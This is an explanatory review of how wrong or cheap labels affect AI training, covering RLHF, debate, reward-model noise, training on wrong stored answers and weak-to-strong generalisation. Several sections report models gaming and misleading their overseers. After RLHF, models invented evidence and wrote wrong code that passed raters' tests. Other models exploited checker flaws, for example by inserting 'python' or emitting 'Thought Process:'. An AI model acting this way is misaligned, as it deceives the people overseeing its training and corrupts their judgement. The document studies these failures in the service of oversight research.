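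*A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* examined 167 sets of eye images that researchers used to test AI. One grader set the reference labels in 17% of them, two graders in 26%, and three or more in 25%. The rest did not report the number of graders. Some studies with a single grader asked for a second opinion only where the AI disagreed with that grader. Such a check can only raise the AI's score, because it misses errors that the AI and the grader share.

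### Questions that defeat careful non-experts

Non-experts can't always make up for missing training with time and a search engine. Chen and colleagues note that experts in biology, physics and chemistry wrote the multiple-choice questions in GPQA (2023). Skilled non-experts who could search the web did far worse on these questions than specialists.

That result doesn't quite prove that a large group of such non-experts would fail. Chen and colleagues show that when there are more than two options, a large crowd's vote goes wrong only if one wrong answer is more popular than the right one. If 40% of people choose the right answer and the rest split evenly among three wrong ones, the crowd gets the question right, but it gets the question wrong if 45% choose the same wrong answer. When people rate a model's answer as correct or incorrect, their errors can't split this way because there is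 only one wrong rating. The model's mistakes will also often be the ones that tempt non-experts.

Training can make this worse by teaching a model which mistakes raters overlook. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested small models on two tasks before and after RLHF. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Raters had three minutes with the passage to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether the model's program was correct, and they could run it. The researchers checked the reading judgements against answers agreed by readers with no time limit, and the programming judgements against a full set of tests.

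The researchers trained the reading model twice, once with a reward model built from judgements of that task and once with a reward model built from Chatbot Arena, a website where the public compares chatbots. For programming, they had noticed that raters usually ran two or three simple tests, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests.

| Task and source of reward | Rater error rate before RLHF | After | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | After |
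|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' answers became barely more correct, but the share that raters approved rose by 6 to 14 percentage points. On the reading task, the trained models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. On programming, they wrote code that was harder to read and that passed the raters' own tests despite being wrong. Raters spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so lack of effort doesn't explain their mistakes.

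By the formula for random errors, the programming labels lost about 95% of their value, since (1 − 2η)² fell from 0.14 to 0.007. The formula doesn't apply to the reading task with the task-specific reward, where the average error rate was 58.5%. At that rate, raters were wrong more often than right on at least some questions, and more votes on those questions would have made the majority vote less accurate.

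Most of these raters had relevant skills, so they mainly lacked time. That is still a reason for caution about cheap labels, which are often cheap because raters make them quickly. The models were also small and date from 2023, and today's models may mislead people more or less often. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for correct answers, the models improved at the tasks, and their remaining mistakes misled people far less often. This ruled out the idea that RLHF makes models mislead people whatever the reward.

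A rater error rate measured before training may therefore be out of date by the end. A company that audits its raters on the old model's answers should audit them again on the new model's. Without the second audit, it can't tell whether approval rose because the model improved or because its mistakes became harder for raters to spot. Checking a few answers by hand won't settle this, since the company's own staff can be persuaded by the same arguments.

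### Helping non-experts to judge

If help raises non-experts' accuracy above one half on the hard items, extra votes become useful again. One proposed form of help is *debate*, in which two AI models argue for opposite answers and a person picks the winner. Each debater has a reason to expose the other's errors, so the judge doesn't have to find them unaided.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, using questions about science fiction stories that the judges couldn't read. The debaters could read the stories, and a program marked which of their quotations came from the text. Human judges were right 60% of the time when they saw only the question and the two possible answers. With a single AI adviser that argued for the wrong answer half the time, they were right 78% of the time. With a debate they were right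 88% of the time, close to the 89% that earlier researchers reported for people who could read the story.

In tests with AI judges, more persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, because the added persuasiveness helped them more when they were defending the right answer, while more persuasive advisers made the judge less accurate. An ordinary rater reading one model's confident answer is in much the same position as a judge with one adviser, which fits what Wen and colleagues found after RLHF.

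Debate also looks affordable. Khan and colleagues collected about 6,500 judgements in more than a thousand hours, so each took at least nine minutes. At $15 an hour, that costs about $2.30, nearly five times as much as a two-minute label. But if errors are random, a label with 88% accuracy is worth 14 times as much as one with 60% accuracy.

But these judges lacked only the text of the story. Once they saw the right quotation, they could trust it and follow any argument about the story. Someone who doesn't understand organic chemistry may not be able to follow the decisive argument, and there may be no short passage that proves it. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without verified evidence, a debater could invent a story in which the wrong answer is right.

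*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) came closer to that harder case. The study used two-answer questions on unfamiliar scientific and technological subjects, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Starting accuracy was low by design, because the researchers chose participants so that about half began with a false belief about the subject. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser made no significant difference. The gain from debate matters here because it turned a crowd that was usually wrong into one that was usually right.

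The researchers then got better results by combining several people's judgements and giving confident people more weight. These groups scored 45.8% before the debate and 65.3% after it. Letting people discuss the question after the debate added nothing. Debate narrowed the gap with specialists, but 65.3% is still far below what one would want from a specialist.

Results for AI judges are less encouraging. In the same study, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, but most other models showed no significant gain, and the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Expanding a panel from three AI judges to seven brought no significant improvement. Forcing three copies of one model to reach a consensus lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. The loss came from panels in which the researchers had given most judges a true belief about the subject. Those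 panels' accuracy fell from 92.6% to 81.9%. When AI judges debated each other in *SLMJury*, every group did worse than its best member.

There are exceptions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people with strong beliefs about COVID-19 judged factual claims correctly 70.1% of the time after a debate. AI judges instructed to imitate people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5% of the time. Still, the advantage of any such method may shrink as models improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites tests of oversight methods in four games. Debate did best for a given gap in ability between judge and model, but every method succeeded less often as the model grew stronger.

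A written critique is a simpler kind of help. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), people who reviewed code with an AI critic described the code's faults much more fully than people who worked alone, but no more fully than the critic did by itself. The critic alone invented faults and complained about trivial ones more often than people working with it did. The people contributed by rejecting false alarms, which a non-expert can do only if they can recognize them.

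Judges' confidence gives some indication of which labels still need an expert. In Khan and colleagues' debates, people were at least 75% confident on 65% of questions, and they were right on 94% of those. Confidence was a much less reliable guide in Carro and colleagues' study, where participants were at least 85% confident in only 28% of their judgements, and a quarter of those were wrong.

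## How much do wrong labels harm the trained model?

A company that knows its raters' error rate still has to measure how those errors affect its model. Researchers study the harm in three ways. Some test the reward model by counting how often it gives the better of two answers the higher score. Some test the chatbot produced by RLHF. Others skip the reward model and train on problems with stored answers, some of which are wrong. The same share of wrong labels can seem almost harmless when researchers test the reward model but serious when they test the chatbot.

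### The reward model's accuracy

In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on about 8,700 pairs of answers from HelpSteer2, a public data set whose raters used a seven-level scale to record how much better one answer was than the other. They replaced some of the labels with random ones, then tested the reward models on RewardBench and RM-Bench, two public collections of pairs in which the better answer is known.

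A random label does less harm than a flipped one because it is sometimes right. If answer A is better, a label drawn at random from the seven levels favours A three times in seven, favours B three times in seven and indicates a tie one time in seven, while a flipped label always favours B. If we count a tie as half an error, replacing 50% of labels at random adds as many errors on average as flipping 25% of them.

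| Labels replaced at random | Equivalent flip rate | Accuracy on RewardBench | Accuracy on RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.843 | 0.654 |
| 25% | 12.5% | 0.804 | 0.655 |
| 50% | 25% | 0.757 | 0.629 |
| 75% | 37.5% | 0.722 | 0.597 |
| 100% | 50% | 0.532 | 0.452 |

The drop from 0.843 to 0.804 may be partly chance. Afsharrad and colleagues also tried moving labels by a single level, for example from "better" to "slightly better". RewardBench accuracy then ranged from 0.808 to 0.846, with no clear trend as more labels were moved, and was highest when every label was moved. These errors hardly matter because they never change which response is preferred, but the spread suggests that two runs can differ by several points by chance. The fall to 0.757 is harder to attribute to chance.

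Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Two Minds Better Than One*, flipped labels outright in three public data sets and trained a small reward model on each. These are its accuracies on RewardBench:

| Training data | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 66.5% | 65.8% | 64.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 71.8% | 70.2% | 66.5% |
| Skywork-Reward | 83.9% | 69.4% | 60.6% |

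The reward model trained on HH-RLHF lost little accuracy from wrong labels, but it had little to lose. On test pairs from HH-RLHF itself, its accuracy fell further, from 68.1% to 60.0%. Skywork-Reward, a carefully selected set of 80,000 pairs, produced the best reward model and the largest loss. The data sets also differ in size and subject, so the comparison can't prove that wrong labels do more harm in clean data.

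By the formula for random errors, 80,000 pairs with 20% of the labels flipped are equivalent to 28,800 correct pairs. Cutting a good data set to 28,800 pairs seems unlikely to lower accuracy by 14 points, so the formula probably understates the harm here. This may be partly because a large network can memorise individual wrong labels instead of averaging them out.

### Why RLHF magnifies the damage

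Zhang and colleagues then tested how this damage affects RLHF. They trained one reward model on clean labels and another on labels with 30% flipped, and used each to train a chatbot. A larger reward model, standing in for a human expert, scored the chatbots' answers throughout training. The scores kept improving with the clean reward model, but with the noisy one they began to fall late in training, while the chatbot drifted further from where it had started.

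The chatbot trained with the clean reward model had a win rate of 74.3%, and the other had 48.7%. The two rates add up to more than 100%, so they are not shares of one contest. Such a gap would have been hard to predict from the reward model's accuracy. Flipping 20% or 40% of the labels in HH-RLHF, the dataset Zhang and colleagues used in their RLHF experiments, had lowered accuracy on RewardBench by only one or two points.

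An accuracy test uses a fixed set of answers, whereas RLHF changes which answers the model gives, in whatever direction the reward model scores highly. If the reward model overrates some kind of answer, training makes that kind more common. With the usual penalty for drifting, the ideal end point of RLHF has a simple form:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(score / β),

where β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the chatbot cites an invented source in one answer in 1,000, and the reward model mistakenly scores such answers 2 points above the rest. In a test set made from the chatbot's answers, only about one pair in 500 would include one, so the mistake would cost at most 0.2 points of accuracy. But if β is 0.2, RLHF multiplies the odds of such an answer by exp(10), or about 22,000. At the end point, 96% of the chatbot's answers would cite an invented source.

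The damage can appear late in training, and real training usually stops well before that point. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, deliberately stopped after 20 steps and saw milder effects. When they left out suspect labels while training the reward model, a Qwen chatbot's scores on three safety tests rose from 0.727 to 0.745, from 0.217 to 0.268, and from 0.658 to 0.684. *CleanRM* (2026), which uses a few clean labels to help correct noisy ones, also reports safer chatbots. Pan and colleagues did not run the same RLHF test with entirely clean labels, so the full harm from the errors was probably somewhat larger than these gains.

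Random flips can produce a consistent mistake if the data contain few examples of some kind of answer. Suppose 30% of labels are flipped, and a kind of answer that is worse than the alternatives appears in only five training pairs. The chance that most of the five labels favour it is 16%. If it appears in 50 pairs, the chance is about 0.1%. More cheap labels therefore help against random errors, if they cover the unusual answers that RLHF might train the model to give.

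More labels don't help if the source makes the same mistake each time. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors in automatic scoring and concludes that the kind of error matters more than the rate. In one experiment it describes, a checker wrongly accepted any answer containing the word "python". The model learned to include the word, and its share of correct answers fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under an accurate checker. When a similar trigger worked only half the time, the model did not learn to exploit it. In another experiment, an AI judge tended to approve answers that opened as if they were about to reason carefully. By the end of training, 94% of the model's outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:".

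Gupta and Joshi also cite a comparison of AI judges in which judges that were at most 81% accurate made the model worse than before training, while those that were at least 92% accurate improved it. If the judges' errors had been random, even 81% accuracy should have improved the model somewhat.

### How many preference labels are wrong?

HH-RLHF may contain many wrong labels even before anyone adds more. Pan and colleagues estimated that 39% of its labels are noisy, which would make each label worth only about 5% of a correct one. The earlier estimate of 25% noise would make each label worth 25% of a correct one, about five times as much.

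The 39% comes from Cleanlab, a program that flags a label when a model's predictions contradict it. Pan and colleagues report no human check of the flagged labels. They also scored answers one at a time, and their count of 321,600 labels is about twice the number of pairs in HH-RLHF. When both answers in a pair are good, one must still be labeled the loser. A model that scores the losing answer alone may well predict that people would like it, and Cleanlab would then flag a label that was correct as a comparison. The same problem would affect SHP, another data set built from comparisons, where Cleanlab flagged 48% of labels. In three data sets that rate answers individually, it flagged between 1% and 6%. This contrast suggests that 39% is an overestimate of the share of pairs with the wrong winner.

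Zhang and colleagues cite a lower figure of 20% to 30% for HH-RLHF, and estimates of 15% to 42% for five other data sets. Some of their examples from HH-RLHF are clear labelling mistakes. In one, a user asks how to steal a neighbour's jewellery, and the response labelled as better explains how to break in, while the rejected response gives no advice and asks what is going on. In other pairs, both responses give reasonable advice on making pizza, and it is hard to say which label would be correct. Counting such pairs as errors overstates the number of labels that better raters could correct.

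### Training on wrong stored answers

The third kind of experiment uses *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), where the label is the stored answer to a problem. The model writes a group of answers to each problem, and a program gives a score of 1 to those that match the stored answer and 0 to the rest. Training then makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

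Suppose the model writes 16 answers to a problem whose stored answer is wrong. Eight are right, four match the wrong stored answer and four are wrong in other ways. The four matching answers score 1 and the rest score 0, so the average is 0.25. Training then encourages the four matching answers and discourages the other 12, including all eight right ones. If no answer had matched, all 16 would have scored 0 and the model would have learned nothing from the problem. The harm therefore depends on how often the model gives the same wrong answer as the stored one.

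Some researchers have claimed that wrong labels hardly matter. Shao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model specialised in mathematics, on answers that were supposedly all wrong. On MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems, it scored within 5% of the same model trained on correct answers.

In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) inspected 20 of these "wrong" answers and found that eight were correct. Shao and colleagues had collected the answers by having the model attempt the problems and keeping the answers that didn't match the stored ones. Some problems had several valid answers, but the data set listed only one. In other cases, the matching program failed to recognise the right answer in a different format.

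To clean the set, the researchers had GPT-5 Pro list every valid answer to each problem. A program compared the supposedly wrong answers with the list, and GPT-5 looked for matches the program had missed. The researchers checked samples of 100 by hand, improved the instructions and repeated the process until a sample contained no errors. They removed 16.4% of the data, which left 12,769 problems whose answers were almost certainly wrong.

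Training on these wrong answers gave accuracy 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than training on correct ones, 10.0 points lower on problems from AIME and 8.5 points lower on problems from AMC, two American mathematics competitions. It was also no better than rewarding the model for putting any final answer in a box. Apparently, the model had mostly learned from the wrong answers to present its answers properly.

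Zhu and Kang found no harmless level of noise. The average loss in benchmark score grew steadily with the share of wrong answers, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%. The wrong answers were easy to learn because the model had produced them itself, and its average reward during training was 149% higher than with correct answers. Training on them reinforced the model's existing mistakes and made its solutions shorter. When given several attempts at each problem, it solved fewer problems than before training.

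Replacing the stored answers with random numbers did even more damage, leaving the model 6.7 to 27.8 points below its starting accuracy. Going by the example above, training should have had little effect, because the model would seldom have matched those numbers. Perhaps the few accidental matches rewarded the model for guessing.

Zhu and Kang then made half of the answers wrong and tried five algorithms meant to stabilize training or correct for errors. None was consistently better than the basic method, and all scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below the basic method trained on correct answers. One of the five adjusts rewards for a known error rate, much like the corrected loss for preference pairs, and it failed even with the true rate. It assumes that errors are equally likely on every problem, but the wrong answers here were specific mistakes the model was prone to make. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason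 Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) adds that many standard corrections rely on estimating how often each label is replaced by each of the others, which is hard when a wrong answer could be anything.

### Human mistakes in database queries

Zhu and Kang also tested errors that people had made. They used BIRD, a public dataset for turning English questions into queries in SQL, the language of most databases. They drew 600 items at random. One researcher proposed corrections where necessary, and a second checked them. They corrected 372 of the 600 queries, or 62%.

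They trained five models on both versions, the largest with 685 billion parameters. Accuracy was 5.7% to 12.1% lower with the original queries than with the corrected ones. The algorithm that adjusts for errors again did not consistently improve results, and it made them worse for one model.

The loss is modest given that most of the labels are wrong. A query can be wrong in many ways, so the wrong labels may have pushed the model in different directions while the correct ones pushed it in the same direction. Several of the models were also large and presumably already knew a good deal of SQL. By contrast, if 62% of preference labels were wrong, the reward model would learn to prefer the worse answer.

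### The case that training tolerates errors

Other researchers have found much more tolerance, which mislabelled data does not fully explain. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Lv and colleagues in which the program reversed its scores on 40% of the problems, giving right answers 0 and wrong ones 1. Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, compared with 75.85% when the scores were correct. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports that reversing all the scores for up to 15% of problems kept the best result within two points of a clean run.

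Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, give a theoretical reason. They define

J = 1 − share of wrong answers accepted − share of right answers rejected.

If J is above zero, right answers still receive a higher average reward than wrong ones, so errors mainly slow learning. If J is zero, the model learns nothing, and if J is negative, the model gets worse. When both kinds of error occur at rate η, J is 1 − 2η, the same factor that governs the value of a preference label.

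Under the theory, a model can recover fully only if training continues long enough. In Rad and colleagues' programming tests at J = 0.3, models scored 16.0 when the checker mostly erred by rejecting right answers and 14.6 when it mostly erred by accepting wrong ones, compared with 20.8 under accurate scoring. A developer with a fixed computing budget would get a worse model in either case, and has more reason to worry about a checker that is too generous than one that is too strict.

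Gupta and Joshi say the two camps disagree because they studied different errors. When a program reverses the scores on a problem, it rewards every wrong answer, so the reward is spread over many mistakes. When the stored answer used for grading is the model's own mistake, that is the only mistake rewarded. Zhu and Kang object that random reversals are unrealistic, because a program that compares answers with a stored one makes the same error every time.

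The results are also closer than the papers' titles suggest. Lv and colleagues' model lost 3.8 points on MATH-500 when 40% of problems had reversed scores, and Zhu and Kang's lost a little over 3 points when half of the answers were wrong. One side compares this loss with the whole improvement from training, which makes it look small. But much of the improvement from 4.82% probably came from learning to present answers in the expected format. In Zhu and Kang's experiment, correct answers added at most 9 points on MATH-500 beyond the gain from the format reward, so a loss of 3 points is at least a third of what they added.

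The harm also depends on which model is trained. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when Lv and colleagues reversed the scores on 30% of problems. Shao and colleagues raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points with entirely random rewards, but Llama models gained little or got worse. The Qwen model may have improved because it had already seen the test. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it could complete 54.6% of them, while Llama-3.1-8B could complete 3.8%. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's review that train a model, 44 use one from the Qwen family, so the literature may make wrong labels look less harmful than they are.

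Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, compared the two families with the harder kind of error. They replaced correct answers with the model's own most common wrong answer, usually in a set of 2,048 problems. Up to 30% wrong answers made little difference in most settings. Qwen models kept most of their gains in mathematics and science even with 70% wrong answers. But Llama models deteriorated at 50%, as did Qwen models on graph puzzles, which were less familiar to them. Some of the "wrong" answers may again have been right, since a program identified them in much the same way as in Shao and colleagues' data.

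### Experiments that vary quantity as well as noise

Most of these experiments vary the share of wrong labels while keeping the number of items fixed. This measures the harm, but a company choosing between cheap and expert labels also needs to know whether more labels would undo it. Zhu and Kang, for example, compared 600 original queries with the same 600 after correction, but did not test whether several thousand original queries would have done as well as the corrected 600.

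Rahman and colleagues varied both the number of problems and the share of wrong answers, but mostly one at a time. With correct answers, Qwen models learned nearly as much mathematics from eight problems as from 2,048, while Llama models needed at least 512. This helps explain why Qwen models tolerated wrong answers, since a set of 2,048 problems with 70% wrong answers still contains 614 correct ones. Llama models got worse when 50% of the answers were wrong, even though the 1,024 correct answers left were twice the number they seemed to need. The wrong answers apparently harmed the Llama models in some way beyond replacing correct ones.

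Zhang and colleagues tested something closer to a real trade-off. They trained one reward model on all of their preference pairs and another on the half that a reward model had fit most easily. RLHF with the smaller set produced the better chatbot. On questions about helpfulness, it won 40.7% of comparisons and lost 21.6%, while the chatbot based on the full set won 32.0% and lost 25.0%. On harmlessness, the smaller set's chatbot won 64.3% and lost 17.7%, while the full set's won 40.3% and lost 20.7%.

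This is consistent with the formula for random errors. If a quarter of the labels are wrong, 100,000 pairs are equivalent to 25,000 correctly labelled ones. Keeping half of the pairs would raise that to 50,000 if the half had no errors, but a random half would be equivalent to only 12,500, so the benefit depends on dropping the right pairs. The selection probably also removed pairs that were correctly labelled but difficult, so it is a poor stand-in for buying fewer labels from experts.

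None of these experiments shows how many cheap labels it takes to match a given number of expert labels in RLHF. To find out, a developer would have to train finished chatbots on different quantities of each kind of label and see which quantities give equally good results. The cheap labels would have to come from real raters or AI judges, because randomly flipping expert labels would not reproduce the shared errors that RLHF is most likely to exploit.

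## What split works best when the model already knows much of the task?

In learning theory, the learner starts with a list of possible rules and no idea which one is right. A language model starts with much more because of *pretraining*. Before anyone labels its answers, it learns to predict the next word across an enormous collection of text, and so picks up a good deal of medicine, law and programming. Labels then mainly show the model which part of its knowledge the developer wants it to use. Researchers call this *elicitation*, and it can take far fewer labels than teaching a subject from scratch.

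Angluin and Laird's formula gives a rough idea of how many labels this prior knowledge saves. Choosing from a million rules required about 3,500 error-free labels with a tolerance of 10%, which was set that low because some wrong rules might be nearly right. Suppose pretraining leaves only 1,000 plausible rules, such as "is this statement true?" and "is this statement polite?", and every wrong rule mislabels at least half of the items. The tolerance can then be 50%, and the formula requires about 85 error-free labels, or about 530 labels if 30% of them are wrong.

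The saving disappears if a wrong rule is close to the right one. A model that has read a lot of human writing may also know what a typical rater would believe. If raters share mistakes, predicting their beliefs fits their labels better than predicting the truth does.

### How a model can outdo its labels

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested how far a poor source of labels holds back a capable model. They worked at OpenAI and wanted to know whether people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. A small model stood in for the people:

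1. Train the small model on correct labels, then have it label new items. These are the weak labels.
2. Train a much larger pretrained model on the weak labels.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct labels, to see how well it could have done.

They then calculated the share of the performance gap that the weak labels recovered:

gap recovered = (large model on weak labels − small model) / (large model on correct labels − small model).

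If the small model is right 60% of the time, and the large model scores 75% with weak labels and 90% with correct ones, the weak labels have recovered half of the 30-point gap.

The large model beat the small one in almost every setting, a result called *weak-to-strong generalisation*, but how much of the gap it recovered depended on the task. On 22 sets of language questions, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap with labels from a model roughly as capable as GPT-2. On chess puzzles, the smallest labellers gave almost no gain, but recovery could exceed 40% when the two models were close in size. The worst result was on preference pairs from ChatGPT's own training data, the task closest to what most feedback budgets pay for. Recovery there was usually around 10% and almost never above 20%.

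Random errors cancel out over many items, but a small model's errors follow a pattern, so cancellation can't be the whole explanation. Burns and colleagues found that larger models copied the labeller's mistakes less often than smaller ones, even though training pushed all of them to copy. This is likely because a large model already represents the right answer but would have to learn another model's pattern of mistakes from scratch. With limited training, it learns to give the right answer but misses much of that pattern.

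More training on weak labels can therefore do harm, because a model that fitted them perfectly would recover none of the gap. On the language questions, stopping at the best point would have recovered 15 percentage points more of the gap than training to the end. Finding that point requires correct labels, so a small expert budget could be useful even if experts supply no training data.

Burns and colleagues also changed the training objective to reinforce the large model's confidence in its own predictions, even where they contradicted the weak labels. This raised the share recovered on the language questions from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest labeller and the largest model. The change helped little or did harm when the two models were close in size.

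A pretrained model may copy people's mistakes more easily than a small model's mistakes. Its training data contains many human misconceptions, so it may need very few labels to learn to repeat them. Burns and colleagues name this as one weakness of their experiment. Another is that the large models' pretraining data probably included examples of people doing similar tasks well. Both weaknesses make weak labels look more useful than they might be when people supervise a system that knows more than they do.

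### How far weak labels can go

Later theory supports the basic effect but ties it to the quality of the labeller. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives upper and lower limits on the large model's error. For the effect to hold, the weak labeller has to do well on new items and be well calibrated, meaning that it is right about 80% of the time when it is 80% confident. The large model must also avoid training too long on the weak labels. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) proves for a different mathematical model that training on weak labels doesn't converge on the truth, however many there are, because the large model's starting point and the labels are both biased and combining them doesn't generally remove the bias.

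Several methods try to use only the weak labels that are likely to help. *Trust Functions* (2026) predicts from the small model's internal activity whether each of its labels is right, and trains the large model on the ones it predicts are right. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) checks whether the large model can already answer the question, and uses a weak label only if it can't. But *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) points out that removing wrong labels can also lower the quality of the remaining questions, so the large model does poorly on hard ones. Its two-stage method improves the questions as well as the labels, and on mathematics it recovered the whole performance gap for some models.

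In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents search for better methods, again using preference pairs, with small open models as both labeller and learner. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and recovered at most 23% of the gap. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then recovered 97% in five days, at a cost of about $18,000. But the agents could make unlimited submissions to a program that scored their predictions against correct labels, so a developer with only weak labels couldn't run such a search.

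The results also depended on the models and data. The agents' best method worked on mathematics and programming too, while another worked on mathematics but failed on programming. The researchers also took a method that had previously recovered 78% of the gap and tried it on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. This method estimates how often the labeller errs on different kinds of item, much as Dawid and Skene's method does for human raters, and combines that estimate with the large model's preferences between the answers. The gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance, because the model's preferences were too weak to correct the labels. Wen, Qiu and colleagues suspect that their way of eliciting those preferences was at fault.

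### Dividing a budget between cheap and correct labels

A company can usually afford at least some correct labels. In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) added a budget to the setting of Burns and colleagues. The tasks were questions with two possible labels, such as whether a proposed answer about a passage or a social situation is right. They set the price of a correct label at one unit of an invented currency. Cheap labels came from a very small model, Qwen-1.5 0.5B, and cost a tenth of a unit each.

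They trained Llama-3 8B, which has about 16 times as many adjustable parameters, first on cheap labels and then on correct labels for different items. This order makes sense because the cheap labels get the model roughly right and the correct ones can then fix the remaining errors. Each stage ended when accuracy on a held-out set stopped improving, and the held-out labels counted towards the budget.

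The version that performed best at most budgets also put two labelled examples at the start of every prompt. The table shows its average results on three tasks. The last two columns follow from the prices, assuming the company spends the whole budget.

| Budget | Accuracy | Cheap labels as a share of all labels | Approximate purchase | Share of money spent on correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
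| 65 | 75% | 100% | 650 cheap | 0% |
| 257 | 77% | 90% | 1,220 cheap, 135 correct | 53% |
| 1,025 | 84% | 30% | 420 cheap, 980 correct | 96% |
| 4,097 | 88% | 0% | 4,097 correct | 100% |

The third column is easy to misread because a label type's share of the labels can differ greatly from its share of the budget. At a budget of 257, nine in ten labels are cheap, but correct labels account for about 53% of the spending. At 1,025, cheap labels are almost a third of the total but account for 4% of the spending.

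Mallen and Belrose describe three regimes:

- **All cheap.** The company can't afford enough cheap labels to exhaust their usefulness, so more of them is the best use of any extra money.
- **Mixed.** Further cheap labels would add little, but the budget doesn't stretch to enough correct ones to do the whole job. The company buys a large batch of cheap labels and spends the rest on correct ones.
- **All correct.** The company can afford enough correct labels to train the model nearly as far as it will go.

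The formula for random errors doesn't allow for a mixed regime, where buying both cheap and expert labels works best, because its exchange rate between the two is the same at every budget. Here the exchange rate rises as the company spends more, because the small model makes consistent mistakes that extra cheap labels can't remove.

Mallen and Belrose's results at other prices roughly show where the exchange rate starts. When they priced a cheap label at half a unit, buying only correct labels worked best at a budget of 257, giving 73% accuracy. So about 650 cheap labels did at least as well as about 257 correct ones, which puts the exchange rate at 2.5 or less. That is far below the cost ratio of 10, which is why cheap labels win at small budgets. These figures are approximate, since the 73% has a margin of ten points either way. At a budget of 4,097, one training method still did best with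 only correct labels when cheap labels cost a hundredth of a unit.

With two examples in the prompt, mixing cheap and correct labels gained little over using correct labels alone. At a budget of 1,025, the mixture scored 84% and correct labels alone scored 83%, a difference within the margin of error. At 257, the mixture beat correct labels by four points, again within the margin, and was only two points better than cheap labels at a quarter of the budget. Mixing helped much more without the examples. At 257, the mixture scored 77%, while correct labels alone could have scored no more than 63%.

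The two examples in the prompt apparently reduced the need for extra labels. Mallen and Belrose found that the quality of the training labels mattered a good deal, but whether the two examples had cheap or correct labels hardly mattered. This fits the idea of elicitation, since even an example with a wrong label shows the model what kind of question it faces. A developer should probably try a better prompt before buying more labels.

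The mixed regime also shrinks when cheap labels improve. Cheap labels alone were more effective when they came from a 4-billion-parameter model instead of the 0.5-billion one, which left less for correct labels to improve.

### Uncertain items and larger models

After the first stage of training, the company can choose which items deserve a correct label. Mallen and Belrose tested *uncertainty sampling*, which picks the items on which the model is closest to 50–50. If the model gives one answer a 97% chance of being right and another a 52% chance, it will probably learn more from a correct label for the second. At a budget of 257, uncertainty sampling raised accuracy from 77% to 79% when there were no examples in the prompt. At 1,025 and above it made no difference, presumably because the company was buying so many correct labels that it mattered less which items got them.

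The two-point gain is barely larger than the margin of error, and experts can't start until the first stage of training has finished. Someone also has to run the model over many unlabelled items to find the uncertain ones.

A similar idea works for written answers. In *Improving Task Diversity in Label Efficient Supervised Finetuning of LLMs*, Arabelly, Nemade and colleagues (2025) bought more demonstrations for the types of task where the pretrained model was less confident. A model that was confident about summarising but unsure about logic puzzles, for example, would get more demonstrations of logic puzzles. On two collections of instructions, this method matched or beat the best existing selection methods and cut annotation costs by up to 80%.

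The best split also depends on the model's size. Mallen and Belrose tested this on MMLU, a collection of exam questions from many subjects, with cheap labels that were 70.2% accurate. Even 1,024 correct labels did not reliably elicit Llama-3 8B's knowledge, but 256 elicited most of Llama-3 70B's. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% accuracy with ten correct labels, the minimum OpenAI's training service accepted.

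With a larger model, buying only cheap labels therefore stops being the best choice at a smaller budget. If a few hundred correct labels are enough, most companies can buy them, and it matters little that each costs 10 or even 100 times as much as a cheap one. The evidence for this conclusion is limited, however. GPT-4o-mini had already gone through OpenAI's training on instructions and feedback, which may have made its knowledge of exam questions especially easy to elicit, and it answered through a different mechanism from the Llama models. Mallen and Belrose also describe their evidence for the mixed regime at other model sizes as weak.

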